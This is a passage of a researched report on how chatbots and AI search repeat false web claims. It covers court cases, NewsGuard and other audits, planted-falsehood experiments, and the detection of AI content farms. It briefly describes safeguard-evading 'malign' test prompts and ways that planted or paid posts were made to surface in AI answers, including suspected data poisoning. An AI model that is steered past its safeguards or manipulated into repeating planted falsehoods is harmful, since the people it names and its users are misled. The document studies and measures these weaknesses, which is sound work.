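This judgment is less certain to help someone in the Bezos family's position, because their false story did appear on other websites. The court's main argument, that Google had added claims of its own, would therefore not apply. But the judgment also covers complaints that may have come from customer reviews, which the court held Google had adopted by rewording them. This suggests that copying a claim from a bad page is not a complete defence, which could matter a great deal when the page's owner is anonymous and Google is the only party anyone can find.

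Another difficulty would be showing that the false report was damaging. Google had to prove the truth of statements that damaged the publishers' reputation. The court rejected a complaint about a supposed partnership with a debt collector because that statement was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, and the publishers had offered no evidence against it. A false report that Eminem sang at a funeral may be similarly hard to challenge, but a false report of a suspension, as in Hope's case, is much closer to the statements the publishers successfully challenged. Private people may also have a claim under European data protection law, which the court did not apply because the publishers are companies.

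The order is also provisional, and Google plans to appeal, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026). Other German courts have taken a similar approach. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes a September 2025 decision in Hamburg that applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication, and a May 2026 decision in Hamm that could bring a related question before Germany's highest civil court. In July 2026, Germany's media regulator decided that AI Overviews and the AI search engine Perplexity must comply with national media law, according to the OECD's *German Regulator Holds Google and Perplexity AI Liable for Misinformation* (2026).

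American law is less settled. A Delaware court has allowed the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to continue a defamation case against Google over false statements by its chatbots, including accusations of sexual assault, according to the OECD's *Google Faces Defamation Lawsuit Over AI-Generated Falsehoods* (2026). The decision does not establish that Google is liable.

The Munich case suggests that people who complain should use the company's own form and explain, with evidence, why each claim is false. Part of Google's defence was that the publishers had not done this. They eventually supplied a sworn statement that they had no connection with the other businesses, which Google could not substantially rebut. Interest in a celebrity's funeral may last a week, but the order came almost four months after the publishers' first letter.

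## How often chatbots repeat false pages

The false account of Jackie Bezos's funeral was a single error, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. Several groups have tried to measure this by asking chatbots about claims already known to be false, and they report that chatbots repeat between 3 and 35 percent of those claims. The rates differ so much mainly because the groups chose different claims, asked about them differently and defined failure differently.

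These rates do not apply to all chatbot answers, because chatbots do much better on ordinary questions about the day's news. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that the best of six chatbots got 95.6 percent right in February 2026, though the questions were multiple-choice and came from BBC stories.

### NewsGuard's audits

The longest series of tests is NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, which began in 2024. For each audit, the company picks ten false claims spreading online about topics such as politics, health and international affairs. It then tests every chatbot on each claim with three prompts. In the innocent prompt, NewsGuard asks about the claim neutrally. In the leading prompt, it assumes the claim is true and asks for more detail. In the malign prompt, it tries to get the chatbot to produce the falsehood, sometimes with instructions for getting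 around the chatbot's safeguards.

For the invented story about Micky Dolenz's car crash, an innocent prompt might ask whether Dolenz had been in a crash in Mississippi. A leading prompt might ask how badly he was hurt, and a malign prompt might request a radio bulletin announcing the crash.

A NewsGuard audit of ten chatbots produces 300 answers. Analysts label each one as a correction, a non-response or misinformation. An answer that repeats a false claim and adds only a warning counts as misinformation.

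| Audit | Repeated the claim | Gave no answer | Corrected the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| First audit, 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025 and attributes the rise in false answers to web search. Chatbots used to decline many questions about recent events because their training data ended too early. By August 2025 they searched the web and answered every question, sometimes relying on hoax sites or content farms.

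But correct answers also became more common. In a press release, NewsGuard (2025) reports that a broader failure rate, which includes refusals, fell from 49 to 35 percent. Among answers that weren't refusals, the share that repeated a false claim rose from 26 percent (18 out of 69) to 35 percent, a much smaller increase than the one in the headline. Whether the chatbots got better or worse depends on how bad a refusal is compared with a false answer. For example, someone who asks whether a friend has died is better off with no answer than with a false yes.

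The size of the increase also depends on which months are compared. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation* reports that chatbots repeated false claims in 90 of 300 answers (30 percent) in the first audit. From that audit to August 2025, the increase was five percentage points rather than 17. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a rate of 20 percent for the month before the 35 percent result, and chatbots are unlikely to have become that much worse so quickly.

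A more likely explanation is that NewsGuard chooses ten new claims for each audit, so each claim accounts for a tenth of the answers. Replacing three claims that chatbots repeat 20 percent of the time with three that they repeat 70 percent of the time would raise the overall rate by 15 points. In its report for June, NewsGuard (2025) blamed fast-moving events, such as the war between Israel and Iran, about which false claims had spread before accurate reporting was available.

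NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28 percent of the time in January 2026, the latest month for which NewsGuard's website gives an overall rate. That rate is lower than in August 2025 but within the range of earlier audits, so it isn't good evidence of improvement. NewsGuard also tested 11 chatbots in May 2026, but readers have to register to download that report.

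### The effect of the question

The overall rate combines three kinds of prompt, and chatbots respond to them very differently. Developments Today's *Prompt framing still breaks AI reliability* reports on a NewsGuard audit of Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral. Le Chat repeated false claims in about 10 percent of answers to neutral prompts, 60 percent to leading ones and 80 percent to malicious ones. The average is 50 percent, and neutral prompts contributed only about three points of that.

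Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *Risky AI*, tested three voice assistants for NewsGuard on 20 false claims. ChatGPT Voice and Gemini Live together gave 27 false answers. Nineteen were responses to the 40 malign prompts, which asked for a script presenting the claim as true. The two assistants answered falsely to eight of the other 80 prompts, or 10 percent. Amazon's Alexa+ repeated none of the claims.

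A chatbot that writes a fake news bulletin on request has weak safeguards, but that doesn't mean it believes the story or that the user is deceived. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends malign prompts on the grounds that propagandists use chatbots this way. That is a fair reason to test for misuse, but the results for innocent and leading prompts are more relevant to collateral corruption.

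Leading prompts are realistic, since someone who has just seen a hoax about an accident on Facebook may well ask a chatbot how the accident happened. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) argues that if a chatbot accepts a false assumption in a question, its web search may favour unreliable pages that support it.

A false assumption in a question can lead a chatbot to a wrong answer even if no web page supports it. The Stanford HAI study changed one detail in some of its news questions, such as who had said something. Four leading models that had scored between 88 and 96 percent on the original questions scored between 19 and 70 percent on the altered ones. Gemini 3 Pro pointed out 80 percent of the false details but chose the correct final answer only 55 percent of the time. The researchers had invented these details, so the wrong answers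 were probably not copied from hoaxes. An audit that uses leading prompts therefore measures the effect of the question as well as the effect of false pages.

NewsGuard also benefits commercially from a high failure rate, because it sells data that AI companies use to tune their models and that advertisers use to avoid hoax sites. That doesn't make its figures wrong, but it is a good reason to look for similar tests by others.

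### A second test of Russian claims

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots had repeated false claims from Russia's Pravda network in 33 percent of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids*, a study published in response in the Harvard Misinformation Review, found a rate of 5 percent. The researchers tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 on 22 April 2025, asking each chatbot 13 questions four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, for a total of 416 answers.

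Of these answers, 21 supported a false claim. Gemini gave 14 of them, which was 13.5 percent of its own answers, while the other three chatbots together had a rate of about 2 percent. The overall rate of 5 percent therefore understated how often Gemini users would see a false claim supported.

The researchers also found links to Pravda sites in 34 answers, or 8 percent, almost all from Copilot. Only four used the links to support a false claim. About two thirds of the other 30 warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to disinformation, while a third treated the Pravda pages as one side of "conflicting reports". Counting citations would therefore greatly overstate how often these chatbots endorsed the claims, although a link can still make a propaganda site look respectable.

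The choice of claims explains little of the gap between 33 and 5 percent. Three of the 13 questions were about broad claims that major news outlets had debunked. Of the other ten, five came from NewsGuard's report and five closely matched obscure Pravda stories. Even if all 21 false answers came from those ten questions, the rate for those ten would be only 6.6 percent (21 out of 320).

Most of the difference probably comes from the prompts, the scoring and the choice of chatbots. The study counted an answer as a failure only if it confirmed the false claim. It criticised NewsGuard for mixing repeated claims with claims that a chatbot had flagged as disinformation, for using prompts designed to evade safeguards, and for not publishing all of its prompts. NewsGuard notes that chatbots may give better answers in later tests because accurate reporting has appeared in the meantime. In NewsGuard's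 *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), the failure rate on Pravda claims was 24 percent, including refusals.

The researchers think data voids, rather than successful manipulation, explain the links to Pravda sites. All 34 links appeared in answers to the ten narrow questions. They argue that if Russian propaganda had widely influenced the models, such links should also have appeared in answers to the broad questions.

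This is good evidence that the lack of other pages matters, but it doesn't rule out manipulation. A propagandist can create a data void by inventing an event that nobody else has covered, and the researchers acknowledge that voids can be artificial. The distinction matters less for pages made for advertising money, because the Pravda results suggest that a page can get into an answer just by being one of the few on its subject, whatever its author intended.

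### Different rates from the same answers

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a newer test, which the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard in July 2026. They chose 15 false claims spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote a neutral and a leading question about each, but no malign prompts. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

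In an NPR test, chatbots debunked foreign propaganda claims in about three quarters of 180 answers and failed to challenge them at all in 12, or 7 percent (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). (Software drafted this article and people edited it.) The remaining answers, roughly 33, were partly right. The failure rate is 7 percent if only complete failures count, but about 25 percent if it includes every answer without a clear correction.

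One partly right answer concerned a false claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The chatbot mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. Under NewsGuard's usual rules, an answer like this would probably count as misinformation.

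NPR also ran the questions through four search engines, which few audits do. On 18 of 120 results pages, or 15 percent, the only relevant links repeated the false claim. This standard was lenient, because a page passed if it had one accurate link among several false ones, but the chatbots still did better than the search engines. The AI summaries above the search results did worse than the ordinary links. Google's summaries were mostly right, while Microsoft Bing's failed more than half the time.

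Google called the questions rare and objected that many of the answers counted as failures included useful context. Bing no longer gives an AI summary for the questions NPR shared with Microsoft, so asking those questions again would make Bing look better even if it had not improved on any others.

The table compares four tests. The rate from *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, discussed below, is the lowest.

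| Test | False claims | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | Ten claims in the news | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 35% |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 claims spread by governments or their allies | Not challenging the claim at all | 7% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids*, April 2025 | Claims from the Pravda network | Confirming the claim | 5% |
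| *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* | 63 stories from influence operations | Repeating the claim | 3% |

### What a fact-check changes

*Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* tested four leading models on 63 invented stories from eight influence operations and collected 2,268 answers. The models rejected the stories in 81 percent of answers and repeated them in 3 percent. The other 16 percent left it unclear whether the story was true. An unclear answer would still be bad for someone a website had falsely reported dead, but a count of repeated claims would miss it.

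The models rejected 93 percent of the stories that at least one certified fact-checking organisation had debunked, compared with 76 percent of the rest. Since the overall rate was 81 percent, only about 29 percent of the answers can have concerned fact-checked stories. Most of these stories had therefore probably never been fact-checked, although they came from known propaganda operations.

The fact-checks may not account for all of the 17-point difference. Fact-checkers tend to choose stories that are spreading widely, which newspapers are also more likely to cover. The models sometimes used the particular vocabulary of a fact-check if it had appeared before their training data ended. This suggests that they had learned some corrections in training, but the researchers describe that part of their analysis as exploratory.

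In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about false claims and fake content circulating online, including AI-generated images and stories about wars and royal family disputes. It asked before and after publishing articles about them, and several models gave misinformation in both rounds.

The second round shows that publishing a correction doesn't guarantee a correct answer, though the corrections may still have made errors less common. Even a clear improvement would be hard to attribute to the corrections, since other news coverage may have appeared and the companies may have changed their chatbots between the two rounds. A stronger test would also track similar false claims that nobody had fact-checked.

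A correction can fail because the chatbot doesn't retrieve it. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment in which models judged whether claims were true. Their score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.27 to 0.90 when the researchers gave them summaries of relevant fact-checks. More reasoning added only about 0.06.

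In the Stanford HAI study, 38.8 percent of 1,497 wrong answers to news questions came from not finding a relevant page, and 32.7 percent came from using a page about something similar but different. When the models found the right page, they almost always gave the right answer. Hoaxes reused under many names, like the Kelce quotation, probably make models more likely to use the wrong page.

### Testing chatbots with planted claims

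Researchers who audit chatbots on existing claims often can't tell which page caused a wrong answer. To avoid this problem, some reporters and researchers have published a harmless falsehood themselves and checked whether chatbots repeated it.

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on a personal website, naming himself the best technology journalist at eating hot dogs. According to the BBC report quoted in Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop*, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews repeated the claim within 24 hours. ChatGPT also repeated it, but Claude did not.

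The Search Engine Journal article also reported that it was easy to influence AI answers, but from an established site that many others linked to. Germain's website normally got very little traffic from search, so a site can't need a strong reputation to influence AI answers. But hardly anyone would ask a chatbot about journalists who eat hot dogs, and no other pages on the subject contradicted Germain's because there were none.

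In a similar test, researchers in Sweden invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in sham papers that they put online in 2024. Several chatbots later described the condition as real. A model may be more likely to repeat a claim from a false medical paper than one from a joke on a personal website. The papers were also online long enough for developers to collect them, so a newer model could have learned about the disease in training or found it through a search.

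Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, ran a larger test on ten Chinese and English-language systems, including ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Perplexity and DeepSeek. They published posts about an invented concept that had never appeared online. Eight of the ten systems cited the posts within seven days, the quickest after about 24 hours and the slowest after more than five days.

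A chatbot can cite a page without using it, so the researchers also put markers in their posts, such as invented names or figures. Any marker that appeared in an answer had almost certainly come from a post. In the most successful case, markers appeared in 65.7 percent of later answers.

Two of the ten systems did not cite the made-up concept within the week. In a related test, the researchers published 40 posts on a WordPress site they hosted themselves, and none were cited within a week. This seems to conflict with Germain's success on a personal website, but search engines may have already indexed Germain's site, while the researchers' site may have been new. If so, buying an established publication, as Brown Brothers Media did, would also make citations more likely.

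The systems also differ in the websites they rely on. Liu and colleagues collected 17,211 citations and found that each system's 20 most-cited websites accounted for between 20.5 and 70.8 percent of its citations. On average, two systems shared only about seven of their top 20 websites. One chatbot may therefore cite a false page that another never uses, and researchers can learn little about the other chatbots by testing only one.

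The researchers also paid a marketing company $14 to publish posts about an invented research topic. Within an hour, one system had cited a post and repeated its markers. This single purchase doesn't show how often such services succeed.

The hot-dog result and the made-up concept are evidence only about retrieval, because the answers changed within hours or days, too quickly for a developer to have trained a new model on the pages. Conditions were also close to ideal for a false page, since no accurate page existed on either subject. Liu and colleagues say they haven't shown a reliable way to change whatever answer they choose. The people who wrote these pages all wanted chatbots to repeat them, so the resulting errors were not collateral corruption, though the same kind of retrieval could produce it.

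### Invented stories about named people

None of these audits gives a failure rate for advertising-funded hoaxes about named people. NewsGuard tests claims in the news, and NPR and the two academic audits tested claims linked to governments or influence operations. Full Fact's test comes closest because it included stories about the royal family, but it mixed them with other kinds of claim.

Chatbots could repeat such hoaxes more often than propaganda. Many celebrity stories are never fact-checked, and almost no stories about private people are. *LLMs grooming or data voids* concludes that ordinary users are unlikely to encounter Kremlin falsehoods, partly because they would have to ask very specific questions about poorly covered subjects. That reason applies less to celebrity hoaxes, because a Facebook post that reaches millions of people can prompt many of them to ask such questions. Obituary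 sites even choose subjects whose names people are already searching for.

But there are also reasons to expect a lower rate. A chatbot may be more careful about reporting a death than about a disputed political event. The absence of any report in a major newspaper should also count as evidence against a famous actor's death, though it would mean very little for a student or a carpenter.

A few claims in the existing audits are about individuals. Blachez and colleagues included a false story that Jonathan Ross, an American immigration officer who had shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis, had trained with the Israeli military. Gemini Live presented it as breaking news, but only after they asked for a podcast segment about it. The result doesn't show what the assistant would have told someone who asked whether the story was true.

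## Detecting fabricated pages and tracing their effects

NewsGuard, which runs the longest series of chatbot audits, also keeps a list of websites that publish machine-written news. In March 2026 it launched a system for finding them with Pangram Labs, whose software detects machine-written text. The software flags news sites that seem to contain a lot of it, and NewsGuard's analysts review each site and remove the false alarms. NewsGuard (2026) counted 3,006 "AI content farms", more than twice as many as a year earlier, with 300 to 500 more added each month.

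A site gets on the list only if a substantial part of its content is machine-written, it doesn't clearly say so, and an average reader would assume that people wrote the articles. The public tracker by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, also requires strong evidence that nobody supervises the site properly, such as chatbot error messages in published articles.

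These criteria don't cover whether the articles are true. A site with accurate machine-written reports of council meetings could qualify, but a hoax site written entirely by hand could not. The listed sites also serve different purposes. NewsGuard links 358 of them, about 12 percent, to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation that is presumably meant more to spread propaganda than to earn advertising income.

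### Counting the sites

NewsGuard's count was 49 sites in May 2023, 840 in June 2024 and 1,254 in a talk in May 2025. Between that talk and March 2026 it grew by about 175 sites a month, so 300 to 500 a month is clearly faster. Some of the increase in pace may come from the new software, which can examine far more sites than analysts could find on their own. At 300 to 500 a month, the total would have reached between 5,500 and 7,500 by December 2026, but a published count later than March is hard to find.

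The true number is certainly higher than NewsGuard's total for 16 languages. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that the journalist Jean-Marc Manach has identified more than 15,000 such sites in French alone. That is five times NewsGuard's total, although Manach may use a looser definition. Fewer than 300 operators run most of the French sites, so looking for operators is more efficient than looking for individual sites. One shared advertising account could expose dozens of sites at once.

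Advertisers can use NewsGuard's list to keep their adverts off these sites, which would reduce the income many of them exist to earn. But the articles can stay online, as they can after Meta removes Facebook pages.

### How often the software is wrong

Pangram's commercial software seems to raise very few false alarms. Visokay and colleagues ran it on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, when language models had written almost nothing on the web, and it flagged two. A free model from the same company flagged 1,593 of the same pages, about 8 percent.

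The free model wrongly flagged far more text on real web pages than in a laboratory test. The researchers had set it to flag only 1 percent of human-written text in a standard collection. On real pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5 percent of those in English and 28.5 percent of those in English and another language. The errors clustered on particular sites, so page templates probably triggered them. Such clustering is a problem for a system that judges whole sites. If errors were independent, the free model would wrongly flag both of two English pages only 0.2 percent of the time, but if a shared template causes the error on the first page, the model will almost always wrongly flag the second too.

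Other tests of the commercial software are encouraging, but small or indirect. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the pages that AI search engines cite, tested Pangram and its competitor GPTZero on 200 human-written and 200 machine-written texts, and neither made a mistake. With only 200 human-written texts, though, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison by Jabarian and Imas in which only Pangram could keep false alarms to 0.5 percent without losing accuracy.

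Partly machine-written text is harder to classify. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that Pangram rarely labeled essays from before ChatGPT "AI", but that false alarms were much more common when "mixed" labels also counted.

The software also misses some machine-written text. The commercial version missed about 13 percent of the machine-written English texts in one collection, judging by figures from Visokay and colleagues, and 29 percent of those in a collection in other languages. Many of these texts came from 2023 models, so the rates for current models could be quite different. Misses matter less when checking a content farm with thousands of articles, because the software needs to recognise only a good share of them.

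All these figures are for the software alone. NewsGuard's announcement doesn't include an error rate for the complete system or the number of flagged sites that analysts reject. The analysts' review should remove most false alarms, but it can't catch sites the software didn't flag.

### Machine-written text and false text

Plenty of machine-written text comes from organisations with good reasons to be accurate. Pangram found AI text in 48 percent of the press releases on PR Newswire, the largest American distributor, in June 2026 (Aerts, 2026, *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written*). *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports signs of AI in about 9 percent of 186,000 articles from 1,500 newspapers. Its figures depend partly on the detector. When the researchers ran 1,000 of the articles through GPTZero, its results differed from Pangram's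 on 118, and in 108 of those only Pangram had found AI text.

Many of the French sites translate or paraphrase real journalism. This harms the newspapers they copy, but the articles may be mostly accurate. By contrast, people wrote the false Facebook posts about Australian bushfires, so even a perfect detector of machine-written text would not have flagged any of them.

Lavigne and colleagues checked a sample of 5,894 posts about Canadian news and found that 54 percent, or about 3,180, were false or unsupported. Removing the whole network would also delete the other 2,710 or so posts in the sample. If the operators used the same software for both kinds, a detector of machine-written text couldn't separate them.

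Somebody would have to check the claims instead. Checking this sample would take one person almost six months of full-time work at ten minutes a post, which is probably too little time. On its busiest day, the network published two thirds as many posts as the sample contains.

A developer choosing training text can sensibly block whole sites. Losing the 2,710 posts would hardly matter, since the real news in them is available elsewhere. Blocking a whole site is harder to justify for a search engine, or when the site has fifteen years of honest articles and six months of machine-written ones.

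### False alarms across a web crawl

Even a good detector would struggle to find fabricated pages in a full crawl, because they are such a small part of it. The share of flagged pages that really are fabricated is

$$\frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

where *p* is the share of all pages that are fabricated, *s* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of other pages that it wrongly flags.

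Nobody knows *p*, so this example is only an illustration. Visokay and colleagues report that an average Common Crawl archive contains about 1.59 billion pages with enough text to analyse. Suppose 159,000 of those pages (one in 10,000) are fabricated, and that machines wrote all the fabricated ones.

| Imaginary detector | Pages flagged | Fabricated pages among them |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises machine-written text perfectly | 382 million | 1 in 2,400 |
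| Recognises falsehood: catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 16 million | 1 in 112 |
| Recognises falsehood: catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 302,000 | About 1 in 2 |

The first row uses the estimate that 24 percent of pages contain AI text. The last row uses a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent, which is about what Pangram's commercial software achieved on old pages. But that software was detecting machine authorship, and no known detector of falsehood has a false-alarm rate nearly that low.

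NewsGuard looks only at news and information sites, which raises the share of candidates that are fabricated. If that share were one in ten, about 91 percent of the flags from the detector in the second row would be correct, and analysts could reasonably review them all. However, the search misses hoaxes on other kinds of site.

False alarms also affect the people who wrote the text. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. According to Visokay and colleagues, the author denies using AI, and the question was unresolved when they wrote.

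### An Italian content farm for about $100

Much of the pessimism about detection comes from an experiment that Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues reported in *AI 'News' Content Farms Are Easy to Make and Hard to Detect* (2024). They took Llama, an early open model trained mostly on English, and trained it further on 40,000 Italian news articles. Repeating one of these training sessions and generating the text would cost as little as $100 in rented computing.

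The researchers then recruited 93 native Italian speakers. For each question, participants read the opening of a news article and a continuation, then judged whether a machine had written the continuation. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Model | Accuracy before training on Italian news | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 83.2% | 69.5% |
| 65 billion parameters | 73.7% | 64.2% |

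Before the extra training, the models sometimes switched to English mid-article, which showed that the text was machine-written. The researchers also examined 100 machine-written texts themselves and found 46 that had no obvious language problems but got facts wrong, which a reader might not notice without checking.

Software did better than people, under conditions that a real investigator wouldn't have. One method, DetectGPT, makes small changes to a passage *x* and asks how much less probable the altered versions are. Its basic score is

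$$\log p(x) - \text{average of } \log p(\tilde{x})$$

where *p* is the probability under the suspected model and each *x̃* is an altered version. A model tends to write passages that it considers more probable than their near variants, so machine-written text usually scores higher. The method was right about 80 percent of the time on the larger trained model. But the researchers chose the cut-off knowing that half of the texts were machine-written, and they had access to the probabilities of the model that wrote them.

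Puccetti and colleagues also tried a stand-in for a model they assumed they couldn't access. A second copy trained on just 3 percent of the news articles gave most of the benefit, but only if both copies started from the same base model. With the wrong base model, detection was often close to guessing. The remaining option, a classifier trained on labelled examples, reached 84 to 92 percent accuracy with 8,000 examples but mostly did little better than chance with 2,000. They concluded that there was no practical way to detect such content farms.

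That conclusion now looks too pessimistic about detecting machine authorship, because Pangram's commercial software doesn't need to know which model wrote a page. Watermarking, which Puccetti and colleagues also considered, has been less useful. In one version, the software that runs a model favours words from a secret "green" list, and a detector counts them. In a 2025 talk on the same work, Rogers called this the most promising solution so far, but said that spammers could easily remove most watermarks and that many open models had none. Watermarking is also a commercial problem for companies, because about 30 percent of ChatGPT users would reportedly stop using ChatGPT if others could detect its text.

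With a better detector, an editor can now learn that a machine probably wrote the 46 fluent but inaccurate articles, but the editor still has to check the facts to find the errors.

### Reputation, agreement and fact-checks

A developer or chatbot could also judge a page by its site's reputation or its author, but neither may be reliable. A site can keep its reputation after the people who earned it have left, as happened at the publications that Brown Brothers Media bought. According to GIJN's *The Rise of AI-Generated ‘News’ and Fake Journalists*, the company later admitted that some bylines "did not identify real people".

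Finding out who runs a site can take months. In May 2026, *The rise and fall of an AI-driven 'local news outlet'* (Payne, 2026) described the search for the people behind the South Florida Standard. *How we cracked the code on an AI-driven 'local news outlet'* (Payne, 2026) recounts how the answer came only in September, with help from the podcast *Question Everything*. Like new hoax sites, most honest new sites have no reputation.

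Agreement between sources is useful evidence only if the sources are independent. Suppose a website is three times as likely to report an event if it happened as if it didn't. Reports from five websites that each investigated it separately would multiply the odds that it happened by 3⁵, or 243. If four of the websites copied the fifth, all five reports together would multiply the odds by only three.

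Copying can also make a true story false. London News North, one of a group of AI-generated local news sites, reported that a school in Enfield would become flats for older people. It seemed to have taken the story from a Connecticut newspaper, which was writing about the American town of Enfield, not the area in north London (Tameez, 2026, *A group of AI-generated local news websites*). A chatbot that compared the two articles would find a real newspaper supporting the story, with the same school, plan and place name.

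False claims can also appear to gain sources as they spread. A content farm called CitizenWatchReport claimed that two American senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine. Russian state media repeated the claim, followed by large social media accounts. Anyone who came across it by then would have found several apparent sources for a story that began on one website.

A fact-check is better evidence, but few exist for private people. A chatbot will usually find no fact-check of a claim about a private person, whether the claim is true or false, so the lack of one is almost no evidence either way.

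### The Editorial

Experienced readers can miss a fabrication even on a subject they know well. In late June 2026 a website called The Editorial had a fabricated story about a media company that bought 47 weekly newspapers, replaced most of their staff with AI, and failed. The people who believed it included a blogger who had recently joined the board of the Tiny News Collective, which supports new local newsrooms.

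The blogger's post, *A right-wing media chain tried to replace 47 newspapers with AI*, quotes some of the details that made the story persuasive. In an Alabama town of 1,800 people, a retired teacher supposedly printed a newsletter at home for 73 subscribers, who paid $20 a year. The story was decently written and seemed to cite its sources well. It also matched what many journalists already feared about AI.

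A reader named Damon Kiesow alerted the blogger, who found that some of the supposedly dead newspapers still seemed to exist. Looking one up might have taken a few minutes, but the blogger first needed a reason to do it, because people don't usually check every newspaper in every article they read.

The blogger put a correction at the top of the post and left the rest in place. That is fair to human readers, but the page still has its original headline, and its account of the invented story is much longer than the correction. A model trained on the page would be trained on both the story and the correction. A link from an established blog could also help the hoax site rank higher in search results, at least until someone removed the link.

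It is unclear why The Editorial published the story. *I have a theory about AI fake news site The Editorial* suggests that the site's articles about journalism were meant to attract links from trusted sites, so that language models would absorb its China-friendly articles about Taiwan and Africa. That would be data poisoning. But the blogger presents this only as a theory, and the site's owner appears to be a Finnish entrepreneur working alone.

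### ProPublica and the oil company

Reporters at ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, had more reason to be suspicious of a website they found in 2026. They were about to publish an article on John Calce, a Texas businessman who had struggled for years to fund one refinery. The website was for another company he had registered, Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, and claimed more than 850 employees and 28 million barrels of storage at six sites around the world.

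The reporters searched for the company's executives and found no trace of them. The links to their LinkedIn profiles were dead. The company's Texas phone numbers were also listed online for a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a doctor's office, and the reporters couldn't reach anyone on those or on the numbers for the Netherlands, Singapore and China. The website's code contained a message saying that a feature wasn't ready yet but that the user could request it "in your next prompt". The registration record showed that the site's address was new and led the reporters to Hostinger, which offers an AI website builder for $2.99 a month.

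Google's AI Overview described the business as real. When the reporters searched for an award claimed on the company's website, the overview listed the company as a notable recent recipient. Google responded that there might not be good information on such uncommon search terms.

ProPublica's original article covered the website in a single paragraph. Hostinger took the site down when the reporters asked about it. Calce's lawyer had already demanded that it remove the refinery company's office address, and said the company had no connection with the site.

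The registered company exists, so a check of the corporate register alone would have supported the website, but everything on the site appears to be fictional. The reporters never learned who made it or why, and there is no sign that it carried advertising, so it may not have been made for money.

A chatbot could do some of these checks, such as searching for each executive or looking up the age of a web address, which takes little effort. But text extraction normally removes the message in the code, and few chatbots will phone a caterer to check one claim. The reporters did this work because an error in a major investigation would have embarrassed them, but an ordinary question about an obscure company rarely justifies as much.

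### With and without web search

Investigating a false answer starts with a claim already known to be false and looks for its source. If the chatbot can answer without searching the web, comparing its answers with and without search helps show whether the claim came from retrieved pages or from training data.

| With search | Without search | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False | Correct, or no answer | The claim came from a retrieved page |
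| False | False, with the same unusual details | The model learned the claim in training |
| False | False, with different details | The model is guessing, and a page supplied the details |
| Correct | False | The model learned a falsehood or is guessing, and a page corrected it |

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so comparing one answer with search to one without isn't enough. If the claim that a student was stabbed appears in 14 of 20 answers with search and 1 of 20 without, retrieval is the likely cause. If it appears in 14 with search and 12 without, the model may have learned the claim, or it may be guessing that students who die suddenly have been stabbed. Asking the same question about several invented students would show how often it guesses this.

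The questions should also be neutral, like NewsGuard's innocent prompts. Even if a model answers them correctly without search, false text in its training data may still have affected it, since such text can change a model's later decisions without changing its direct answers.

This test has practical limits. Users can't turn off retrieval in Google's AI Overview and still get the same summary. Developers can often use a model without its search tool, but it may not be the same version that answered the original question. Dates can be more decisive, because a model can't have learned a claim from a false page that first appeared after its training data ended.

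### Searching the training data

If the claim seems to come from training, a researcher can look for it in an open corpus such as Dolma 3. A simple search finds exact words, so it works well for an unusual quotation but much less well for an event. A search for "stabbed to death" would miss a page that says an attacker killed the student with a knife, and a search for a name could miss a page that spells it with one look-alike letter.

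Gottesman and colleagues designed LMEnt, their labelled version of Wikipedia, partly to solve this problem. A researcher can search it for a person or thing rather than a string of letters. The group assigned each label, an identification number, using Wikipedia editors' links, software that matches names to entries, and software that works out what words like "they" refer to. A search for the Buffalo Bills football team can find "Buffalo" where it means the team and skip it where it means the city.

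LMEnt found more relevant passages than ordinary text searches did for 66 to 80 percent of the people and things tested. More than 97 percent of its results were relevant, even in long lists, while the figure for text searches fell as low as 27 percent.

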